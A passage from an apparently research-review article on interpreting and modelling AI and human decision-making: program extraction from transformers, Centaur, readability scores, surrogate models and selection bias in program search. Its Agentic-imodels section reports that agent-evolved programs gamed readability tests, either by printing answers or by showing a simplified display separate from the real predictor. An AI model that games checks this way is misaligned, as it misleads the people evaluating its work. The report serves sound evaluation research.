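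Two of the published programs have a match accuracy below 90% in their final form. Replacing the learned operations with primitives lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% for a program that finds the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for a counting program. For both tasks, a program extracted from another transformer stayed above 90%.

Pruning shows that the remaining parts are sufficient to reproduce most of the outputs, but not that the original transformer relies on them alone. If three heads all count letters, pruning can remove two of them without affecting the answer, even though all three contribute in the intact network. The learned constants can also compensate for some of what pruning removes, because the software tunes them to reproduce the original output. A stricter test, used in work on causal abstraction, changes an intermediate value in both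 the program and the network and checks whether their outputs change in the same way. More than one internal explanation may still pass this test.

The extracted programs are fairly stable when the procedure is repeated. For 10 of 21 transformers, every pruning run that reached 90% gave the same program. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten transformers trained to find the most frequent letter, but all ten gave the same program because the code doesn't record which head did the counting. Harder tasks gave more varied results. Nine transformers that learned to copy lists backwards produced four different programs. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, and some may depend on which of several equivalent parts the pruning kept.

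### Attempts on general language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, which has to store grammar and many facts. They suggest that language models may contain short subprograms for particular tasks, as induction heads indicate, but they have not tested their method on a language model.

Modern designs add a practical obstacle, because the decompiler works on transformers that, like GPT-2, learn a separate code for each position. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) says that current language models break this assumption and several others behind RASP and Tracr. The paper also mentions work by Yan and colleagues that extracts circuits from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. A circuit is a map of the connections that matter for some behaviour. It usually applies to inputs of one particular form, and someone still has to work out what each part computes.

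In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) got further with general language models by trying to explain only individual attention heads. They wrote programs for heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received examples of the attention weights a head gives to words in short children's stories, and wrote a Python function to predict those weights from the text. This applies program induction to one part of the network instead of the whole agent.

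To score a program, Hayes and colleagues divide the overlap between the predicted and real weights by their combined extent:

IoU = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

If a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, a program that gives everything to the first token scores 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. The best programs averaged between about 0.6 and 0.8 for the three GPT-style models, and a substantial fraction of heads scored below 0.6. For nearly all the heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own program. Many of the best programs give most of the weight to the first token.

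Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention patterns of some heads in the language models with programs, starting with the best matches. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is the inverse of the text's normalised likelihood, which therefore fell by about 14%. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000% when used for only 5–10% of heads.

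Deleting heads is a stronger baseline. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted, so the first heads replaced probably mattered little. Programs that replace such heads are almost no help in explaining how the language model makes decisions. Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only where a head gets its information, because the rest of the network still determines what information the head passes on and how later layers use it.

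Another approach is to give the weights to a language model and ask what they do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tried this with Claude Opus 5.5 on the middle layers of three small transformers, which had learned to predict Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that measurements had identified as responsible for copying. But it named English as the training language each time, which was wrong for two of the three networks. Kundu concludes that Claude can find structures it recognises but otherwise makes likely guesses. The copying head is an induction head, a well-known structure, so this result doesn't show that Claude could find an unfamiliar algorithm.

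Simulating a network from its weights seems even harder. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), researchers trained a language model to predict a small transformer's output from its weights and an input. Accuracy plateaued at 45%, about what a classifier could achieve while ignoring the MLP weights. The language model could not learn to carry out several calculations in sequence, and an extracted program has to describe such a sequence.

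## Readability and accuracy compared with neural predictors

Huang and colleagues could check each extracted program against the transformer it came from. Researchers can compare a program inferred from behaviour only with the agent's choices. If those choices are partly random, even a perfect behavioural model will get some of them wrong. A normalised likelihood of 0.57 might therefore mean that the program has missed a pattern or that there is little left to find. Researchers often use a neural predictor to distinguish between these possibilities.

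### Estimating the highest possible score

Suppose an agent in some situation picks the left slot machine at random 80% of the time. The best possible model assigns exactly those probabilities, and over many choices it scores

0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2 ≈ 0.61

Guessing scores 0.5, so a program that scores 0.57 achieves about two thirds of the available improvement over guessing, although 0.57 looks low compared with a score of 1.

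*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) makes the same point in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. The higher the entropy, the lower the best possible score. Entropy is hard to estimate when an experiment has many possible responses or rarely repeats a situation. The paper therefore suggests training a neural network on the choices and using its score to approximate the best possible score, provided there is enough data.

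A neural network trained on too little data tends to give too low an estimate of the ceiling on predictive accuracy, because it misses patterns or memorises noise and so does worse on held-out choices. This probably happened in rock-paper-scissors, where some evolved programs beat a recurrent network that Wang and colleagues think had overfitted. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed four common ways to estimate the ceiling and found that existing methods put it too low in different settings.

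The ceiling on accuracy should be easier to find for a language model than for a person. A person's first answer to a question may affect their second, but a researcher can send a language model the identical prompt a hundred times and count the answers. If the model answers without reasoning first, some software reports the probability of each possible next word directly. A neural predictor is still useful when there are too many situations to test each one repeatedly.

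### Centaur

The best-known neural predictor of choices is itself a language model, but it models people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (training it further) on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, put each participant's whole session into one prompt and trained the network to predict only the participant's responses. They trained only a small set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's own.

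They then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen and on altered experiments. The table converts their results to normalised likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Two-stage task with a new cover story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Slot machines with three options instead of two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

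Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The cognitive model's 0.38 in the last row is barely better than guessing among three options, but the model had to reuse parameters fitted to a two-option task. A program fitted to the three-option task might have done much better.

In four economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of an artificial agent's with matched statistics. A researcher who wanted a neural baseline for Gemini or Claude would therefore need to train a network on that model's own choices.

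The cognitive models in the first row were also at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants. Psychologists usually fit each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Suppose one person repeats the previous choice 90% of the time and another switches 90% of the time. A program that repeats the previous choice with probability p can score only 0.50 if both people must share the same p, but 0.72 if each has their own. Centaur can adjust to either person because its prompt includes their earlier choices, so it would beat the shared program by a wide margin even though the program's structure was right for both people.

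### Does Centaur explain anything?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Bowers and colleagues (2025) reply in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. Their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

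Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, value the data set but argue that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn to predict such memories as readily as real ones, so its success with real ones does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

Other critics have asked where Centaur's accuracy comes from. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for four tasks. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". When they left only the sequence of choices, with no description of the options or results, it still beat the cognitive models on two. Centaur did worse in all these conditions than with the original prompts, so it also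 uses the rest of the text. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu likewise trace much of its advantage to links between successive choices, and found that without the choice history it fell behind the cognitive models on some tasks.

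The test with the false order is weaker evidence against the network than it looks. The prompt still contained the person's earlier choices, which plainly did not follow the order, so it made sense for a network trained to predict that person to ignore it. The test with choices alone is stronger evidence, but it also reveals a weakness in the cognitive models. They had the details of the task and still predicted less accurately than a network that saw only a string of letters, so they must have been missing habits or individual differences that show up in the choices.

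Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting the next choice and generating a series of choices, which also matters for programs. In one of their tasks, a player chooses between two slot machines, one that pays 80% of the time and one that pays 20%, and the two swap after 50 plays. Suppose a player switches machines once, soon after the swap. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows it never switches. When Centaur played on its own, some runs never switched either, and on average it adapted less than Llama had before fine-tuning. In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a cognitive model built for the task was better than Centaur at both prediction and play.

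Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own. On a slot-machine task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adapt to how many plays were left. These findings are compatible, because a player can earn a human-like total without making human-like choices.

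According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. The team had already accepted part of the criticism in their original paper, which leaves turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They now want to find out which computations inside Centaur correspond to particular decision processes, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. A more practical defence of Centaur is that an unreadable network can help researchers find a readable rule.

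### Using the network to improve a rule

Binz and colleagues tried this on the product-rating task that Rmus and colleagues also used, in which four experts each approve or reject each of two products. Participants know the experts' validities, which are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. An expert's validity is the probability that the expert is right when approving only one of the products.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 read the records and proposed that people choose the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. As a program, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Like BIC, the AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so there was a lot left to predict. The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer approvals but a better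 expert behind it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a blend of two sets of expert weights:

weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

If only the best expert approves of product A and only the two weakest approve of product B, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so the program favours A when σ is above about 0.62. With σ and a noise parameter fitted to each person, the program had an AIC of 71.7, level with Centaur's.

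In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had another language model, Qwen3-32B, make the revisions. After five rounds, its programs had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best also reached 71.7.

In both studies, the researchers revised and fitted the rules on the same choices they used for scoring, while Centaur was not trained on data from those people. The AIC corrects for the number of parameters but not for the search for a good rule. The tie between the rules and Centaur is therefore less impressive, though a rule with two parameters has little room to overfit.

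*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The study tested the theories on ten human experiments and reports that they can generalise to people. That would make Centaur useful for building theories even if its critics are right that it is not itself a theory.

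### When programs keep up

The comparison depends heavily on the amount of data. The product-rating study had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a large network from scratch, and a two-parameter rule was enough. Networks tend to gain more from larger data sets. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 13,102 choice problems to predict what share of people would choose each option. One such problem offers a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92.

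| Predictor | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Best neural network from a 2021 study | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 12.0–12.4 |
| Language model that writes out its reasoning | 12.2 |
| Prospect theory with neural components | 14.3 |

Prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, kept some of its readable structure here and was the least accurate. The comparison is rough because the first and last figures come from the earlier study and were obtained with numerical inputs.

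The version that writes out its reasoning is readable in a different way, and it is not measurably less accurate than the other fine-tuned models. However, it writes a new explanation of several hundred words for every problem, so a reader has to check thousands of separate explanations instead of a single rule.

Programs also predict better when a few running totals capture everything relevant in the agent's history. Q-learning, for example, needs only one number per option. If a choice depends on many details from long ago, a short program is likely to miss some of them. This may be why Cho and colleagues' state machine, which remembers only the last activity, predicted the coding agent's steps less well than a recurrent network did. A single network can also cover more tasks, as Centaur does with 160 experiments that would otherwise need many separate programs.

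Individual variation should be less of a problem for models of language models, because repeated runs with the same prompt can reasonably share one set of parameters. The problem returns if a researcher pools several language models or prompts in one data set.

### Measuring readability

Giving up accuracy only makes sense if the program is easier to understand, and that is harder to measure than accuracy. The simplest measure is the number of fitted parameters. The rock-paper-scissors programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro have ten each, but this number leaves out the tables and rules around them. Program length has a similar weakness because it doesn't count the code that each line calls. For example, the line `move = network(history)` is very short but runs a whole neural network.

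Kasenberg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort, which the computer scientist Maurice Halstead introduced in the 1970s. It counts a program's operators (symbols such as `+` and `=`) and its operands (the names and numbers they act on). If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of *distinct* operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of times they appear, then

volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

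difficulty = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

effort = difficulty × volume

Here is the Q-learning update written in an awkward way:

```
Q = Q + a*r + -a*Q
```

The program has four distinct operators (`=`, `+`, `*` and `-`) and three distinct operands (`Q`, `a` and `r`), with six operator uses and six operand uses. The volume is 12 × log₂ 7, or about 33.7, and the difficulty is 2 × 2 = 4, so the effort is about 135. The usual form, `Q = Q + a*(r - Q)`, does the same thing with an effort of about 84, not counting parentheses. Halstead effort therefore depends on how a program is written as well as what it does. This is useful in an evolutionary search because it favors tidier code, but a low score doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result.

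Simulatability is a more direct measure. It asks whether a reader can work out a program's output from its text alone.

### Testing readability with language models

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the reader. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote a program that learns to predict a number from a table of data. Each fitted version had to print a text description of itself, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered questions using only that text.

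In one test, the description included the equation

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and a question asked for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. Other questions asked which input mattered most or how a change would affect the output. For this equation, GPT-4o failed a question that required working backwards from an output to the input that would produce it. The readability score is the share of questions answered correctly, and the final score used 157 tests that played no part in the search.

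The standard methods showed a clear trade-off between readability and accuracy. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, predicted best but passed only 17% of the tests, while ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less well. One of the evolved programs, HingeEBM, seemed to avoid this trade-off, passing 71% of the tests and predicting almost as well as TabPFN.

However, HingeEBM prints a simplified version of the equation it uses to make predictions. GPT-4o reads the simplified version, but the accuracy score is for the full equation. The tests allow small numerical errors, so a good approximation can pass. Of the ten evolved models that the researchers examined closely, eight had a display designed separately from the predictor. In the rock-paper-scissors study, by contrast, researchers read the same code they had scored.

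Some of the evolved programs exploited the development tests more openly, by printing the answers in their descriptions. This became clear on the held-out tests. The scores don't seem to depend much on which language model does the reading, since GPT-5.4's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and Claude Haiku 4.5's did at 0.85.

Singh and colleagues did not test human readers, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people. Evolved programs may be hard to read, since Kasenberg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both misread or misdescribed parts of their own. Readers who know a program less well will probably make more mistakes. Researchers could test readability fairly cheaply by showing people the code and some new histories, asking them to predict the program's next choice, and running the code to check. Comparing these people with a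 second group that saw only examples of the agent's play would show how much the code helps.

### Names that the fit never tests

Names and comments probably cause some of these misreadings, because a human reader may rely on them heavily even though they don't affect how the program runs. Renaming `learning_rate` to `x7` leaves the program's predictions, likelihood and Halstead effort unchanged.

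One of the starting programs for the automated version of the product-rating study represents a strategy called take-the-best, in which people follow the best expert who distinguishes between the products. Its code gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and stores them under the name `validities`.

The experts' actual validities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The numbers in the code only ensure that each expert outweighs all the weaker ones combined. If they were taken as a person's beliefs about validity, that person would think the best expert is never wrong, the second is no better than a coin toss and the other two are usually wrong. A good fit would support the ranking of experts, but it would provide no evidence about what people believe about validity.

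When a language model writes candidate programs, it chooses the names in the code before anyone has fitted the code to the data. It might call a parameter `exploration_bonus` because the idea is common in psychology, but fitting might then give the parameter a negative value, so that the program avoids unfamiliar options. Replacing all the names with neutral ones before interpreting a program would help to separate what the code does from what the names suggest.

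### Surrogate models of medical predictions

Medical researchers have applied a simpler kind of readable model to language models themselves. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fitted regression equations to the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. These equations are surrogate models, which are simple formulas that approximate a complicated system. The researchers chose the form of the equation in advance, so they did not need to search for a program.

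In one experiment, Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients with different ages, sexes, races and levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. They asked each language model to estimate how well each patient's kidneys filtered blood. An older medical formula multiplied its estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that doctors have since rejected. The researchers fitted an equation of the same form to the language models' answers to see whether the adjustment still appeared in them.

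| | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate if a matching white patient's is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected 2009 formula | 1.159 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55.4 |

Doctors generally treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could hide the disease in a Black patient. With one number per language model, the problem is easy to see and to compare across models. The evidence that race affected the answers is fairly strong, because the researchers assigned race independently of the other details.

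It is less clear how closely the equations match the language models. In a separate experiment on heart disease, Han and colleagues checked their surrogates against the health records of 357,113 people. The surrogate for GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical formula. That shows the equation is useful for predicting heart disease, but it could still differ from GPT-4 in many individual cases. Testing how closely the two match would mean measuring how well the equation predicts GPT-4's answers for new patients.

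The language models' own kidney estimates clustered around particular values, while the surrogate equations gave a smooth spread. Han and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, and it may be one for a doctor who wants a consistent estimate. But it is an error in describing the language models, because the clustering is a regular feature of their answers and the equations leave it out.

The equation for kidney function also has a single multiplier for race. If a language model applied the adjustment only to patients with high creatinine, the equation would show a smaller effect for everyone. A neural predictor trained on the same 20,000 cases could reveal that the equation is missing something by predicting held-out answers better. The researchers could then look at the patients where the neural predictor most outperformed the equation, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, and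 add the missing rule.

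## Overfitting and rival programs that fit equally well

Adding rules to a program until it predicts as well as a neural network can go wrong in two ways. The new rules may fit noise, meaning accidents in the recorded choices that won't recur, or they may fit a real regularity that a quite different program fits equally well. Testing on more records of the same kind will reveal that a program fits noise, but it may never distinguish between two programs that both fit well.

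### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin, and 10,000 programs each predict 150 of its choices independently of one another. The programs have no parameters to fit, and in the long run each will be right half the time. But over 150 choices their scores will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the best program will typically be right about 65% of the time. On the next 150 choices it will drop back to about 50%.

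A program can overfit if it is large enough, as RPNI did when it stored nearly all its training traces. Searching over programs can also overfit, even if each one is too small to memorise its training data, because choosing the best one is itself a way of fitting the data. Parameter counts don't account for this search. Wang and colleagues point out that their rock-paper-scissors programs all have the same number of parameters and the same amount of data, so the BIC penalises them all equally. A program chosen from thousands therefore gets the same penalty as one a psychologist wrote in advance.

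A candidate selected for its high score tends to do worse on new data, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Evolutionary program search also keeps changes that improve the score, though the study tested prompts rather than behavioural programs.

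A bigger search can produce a worse result. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares five sources of candidate designs for training image classifiers. The researchers scored the candidates after one pass through the training data, then retrained some of them for 20 passes. In one experiment, brute-force search had the highest average score after one pass but the lowest after retraining. The paper attributes the language models' better results partly to their small pools of at most 270 candidates. It notes that testing this explanation would require retraining an equally small random sample of the brute-force candidates.

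### How far luck can raise a score

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for one program chosen before anyone looks at the data. If the program scores between 0 and 1 on each of n independent games, the probability that its average is more than γ away from its true long-run value is at most 2exp(−2γ²n). With K programs, the probability that at least one of them is this far off is at most K times as large. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, sets this total equal to δ and solves for γ:

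γ = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores are within γ of their true values, including the score of whichever program the researcher picks.

In the rock-paper-scissors study, each language model played 300 games, half of them for evaluation. With n = 150 and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| Candidates fixed in advance (K) | Largest error (γ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
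| 100 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

The bound grows slowly with K because K is inside a logarithm, but 0.21 is still large. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.174 more than random guessing, so this bound alone couldn't establish that the program beats guessing.

The bound is a worst case. It allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1 from game to game, and for candidates whose errors are unrelated. *ERM with finite hypothesis classes* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the example of changing one parameter by 0.00001. The bound counts the result as a new candidate, although its errors will be almost identical to the original's.

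Paired comparisons use this similarity. If two programs predict the same games, an unusually erratic game lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. When each prediction is either right or wrong, Hu and Tang note that only the items on which the two programs differ contribute to the difference in their accuracy. Suppose two equally good programs differ on 10% of 150 items. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.1/150), or 2.6 percentage points. If each program were right half the time and were tested on a separate set of 150 items, the standard error would be 5.8 points.

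The bound can also be too optimistic if n counts choices instead of games, because choices within a game depend on one another. The 150 games contain about 45,000 choices, and using n = 45,000 gives a misleadingly small 0.012 for 10,000 candidates. For a single long sequence of choices, Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, proved a different guarantee, which applies when researchers fit the candidates on the early choices and use the later ones to pick the winner. The allowance for the number of candidates again grows only with the logarithm of that number. However, this guarantee covers how close the winner's predictions are to the agent's true probabilities, not how accurate the winner's reported score is.

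The condition that candidates are fixed in advance matters just as much, and an evolutionary search violates it by writing new programs in response to earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that reusing one test set in this way can bias the result by up to roughly √(K/n). With 10,000 candidates (K) and 150 games (n), that is more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bias is often much smaller in practice. The paper cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks remained useful after years of reuse, and it proves tighter bounds for models that make similar predictions.

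### The games that chose the programs

Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping the even-numbered games out of their search. But they used those games both to pick the "simplest-but-best" programs and to calculate the programs' scores in the five-by-five matrix. They had no third set of games, although the appendix describes the even-numbered ones as reserved strictly for the final assessment.

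The reported scores are therefore probably a little too high, by an unknown amount. Each program also has a small advantage in the matrix on the games of the player it models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's evaluation games helped to choose the Gemini 2.5 Pro program but not the human program. This is unlikely to explain why the human program scores 0.031 lower on those games, but it could easily account for differences of 0.001 or 0.002.

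The choice of program is a bigger concern than its score. The rule accepts programs within 0.005 of the best score that any program achieved. That best score is inflated by luck because it is the highest of many, so the cutoff is too high and favours more complicated programs. But there are also many simple programs, and any of them could clear the cutoff by luck. With a different sample of games, the rule might have picked a program with an opponent model of another size, and that size is the paper's main finding. Researchers could check this with little extra work by resampling the evaluation games many times, reapplying the rule and counting how often the chosen program for Gemini has a 3×3 table.

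### Remedies for fitting noise

The simplest precaution is to choose the final program by its score on data the search did not use. *FunSearch*, the tool that Castro and colleagues adapted, returns the program with the highest score in the search. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) compares the two approaches in a search for faster ways to state logic problems. For every search strategy tested, the final program was faster on new problems when it was chosen on separate validation problems. The winner's validation score is still too high, because that score was used to choose it.

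In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) add that the validation score must vary little from sample to sample, as well as being right on average. If it varies a lot, the search will pick candidates that scored well by luck.

A final test set that the researcher doesn't use until after choosing a program gives an unbiased score, though the score can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a reported improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A test set also works only once. If the researcher revises the program after a disappointing score, later programs are no longer independent of the test data, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. This is less of a problem with language models than with human subjects, because a researcher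 can usually have a model play another few hundred games as long as it is still available.

Nested cross-validation avoids setting aside one large test set. In a five-fold version, researchers split the games into five parts and run the whole program search, including any choice of the simplest program, on four of them. They score the winner on the fifth part and repeat until each part has served as the test. The average score is a fair measure of the search procedure, but not of any single program. Each of the five searches may return a different program, and a sixth search on all the data may return yet another, which no held-out games have tested. This makes the method awkward for researchers who want to interpret one program. The method also requires five full searches, each with thousands of candidates.

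Nested cross-validation also cannot repair a bad split, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers. If related records end up in both the training and test data, the score will be too high for new cases. Splitting the rock-paper-scissors games into odd- and even-numbered games almost certainly put games against every bot in both halves. The scores therefore measure how well a program predicts play against familiar opponents. To measure how well it predicts play against unfamiliar ones, researchers would have to hold out all the games against some of the bots.

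Description-length penalties limit what a search can gain from complicated programs. The score to minimise is

bits needed to write the program + bits needed to write the choices with its help

where a choice to which the program gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A rule that memorises accidents costs more bits than it saves. The penalty does little when the record is long, however. Over 45,000 choices, raising the normalised likelihood from 0.502 to 0.507 saves about 640 bits, enough to pay for 80 characters of ordinary text. Description length could therefore favour a more complicated program than the 0.005 rule does.

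The penalty can also replace the requirement to fix the candidates in advance. Instead of dividing δ equally among K programs, give each program of b bits a share of δ × 2⁻ᵇ. With a suitable code, these shares add up to no more than δ across every program in the language, and the bound becomes

γ = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The bound holds no matter how the search found the program, as long as b includes the bits for its parameters. But even a 40-bit program has a bound of 0.32 on 150 games, so in practice the bound rarely gives much assurance.

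Repeating the search shows whether its result is stable. If several runs with different random seeds all produce a 3×3 opponent model, that result probably isn't due to noise in the search. But runs on the same games are exposed to the same chance patterns, and a language model that has memorised the scientific literature may propose the same familiar mechanism every time. Wang and colleagues kept only the best of three runs, which added another round of selection. Comparing the opponent models from all three runs would have been more informative.

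### Two rules for leaving a slot machine

None of these remedies helps when two programs both fit real patterns in the data. Suppose an agent plays slot machines that pay every time until they run out of money and then never pay again. After each play, the agent decides whether to stay or leave, and two short programs could describe its decisions. The list of results since the agent arrived at the machine has a 1 for each play that paid and a 0 for each play that did not.

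```
def streak_rule(results):
    return "leave" if results[-2:] == [0, 0] else "stay"

def total_rule(results):
    return "leave" if results.count(0) >= 2 else "stay"
```

The streak rule leaves after two losses in a row, and the total rule leaves after two losses altogether.

| Results so far | Streak rule | Total rule |
|---|---|---|
| paid, paid | stay | stay |
| paid, lost | stay | stay |
| paid, lost, lost | leave | leave |
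| lost, paid, lost | stay | leave |

On these machines, losses never come before wins, so the history in the last row can't occur. Both programs would score perfectly on a million held-out games. If the agent moved to machines that pay at random, the programs would soon make different predictions. The two versions of win-stay-lose-shift described earlier are an even harder case, because they make the same predictions for every history.

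Leo Breiman, a statistician, named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard tests but "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose expected error is within ε of the lowest possible. For programs scored by likelihood, the equivalent is every program φ with

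ℓ(φ) ≥ ℓₘₐₓ − ε

The simplest-but-best rule in the rock-paper-scissors study nearly computes such a set, with ε = 0.005, and then keeps only one member.

A large set of programs that fit equally well helps someone who only wants a readable summary. The 2025 paper on Breiman argues that for most noisy tables of data, very simple models predict about as well as complicated ones. But the larger the set, the weaker the reason to think the readable program is correct. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment by Spieker and colleagues on predicting the actions of self-driving cars, in which models with similar accuracy had clearly different explanations for the same predictions. LeGris and colleagues had the same difficulty with aliased programs for wrong answers.

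Which program is shorter depends on the language they are written in, so choosing the shorter one doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose each symbol takes 5 bits and the language has a built-in operation for the current losing streak. The streak rule might then take 3 symbols, while the total rule, which needs its own counter, takes 7. The difference is 20 bits, so a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the streak rule by about a million to one. If the language had a built-in count of all losses instead, the same prior would favour the total rule by the same ratio.

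Jha and colleagues defend the search for short programs as theoretically optimal for generalisation, citing work on algorithmic probability. In that theory, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most the length of a translator between them. But a translator may be far longer than the programs being compared, so this limit is little help in choosing between two rules of a few dozen bits.

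Counting parameters has the same weakness. Ng shows that, for n inputs, one can write the set of all straight-line boundaries between two classes with n + 1 parameters or with 2n + 2. With two inputs, that is three parameters or six, and BIC would penalize the longer version for three extra parameters that add no new boundaries.

### Choosing an input that separates the rivals

A better way to decide between two programs is to find a situation where they disagree and see what the agent does. For short programs, a computer can run both on every possible history, starting with the shortest. Of the 14 histories of one to three results, the streak and total rules disagree on two, "lost, lost, paid" and "lost, paid, lost". The second is the better test, because in the first the agent would already have left under either rule.

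A researcher can write this sequence into a language model's prompt and ask for the next choice as often as necessary, whereas an experimenter working with a rat would have to arrange for the sequence to happen. Suppose each rule allows a 10% chance of departing from its prediction. Every "stay" then multiplies the odds in favour of the streak rule by 9 (0.9/0.1), and every "leave" divides them by 9.

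In 20 runs, the streak rule predicts about 18 "stay" answers and the total rule about 2. If the language model stays 12 times, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the streak rule. But neither rule predicts a number close to 12, so it is sensible to conclude that both are wrong.

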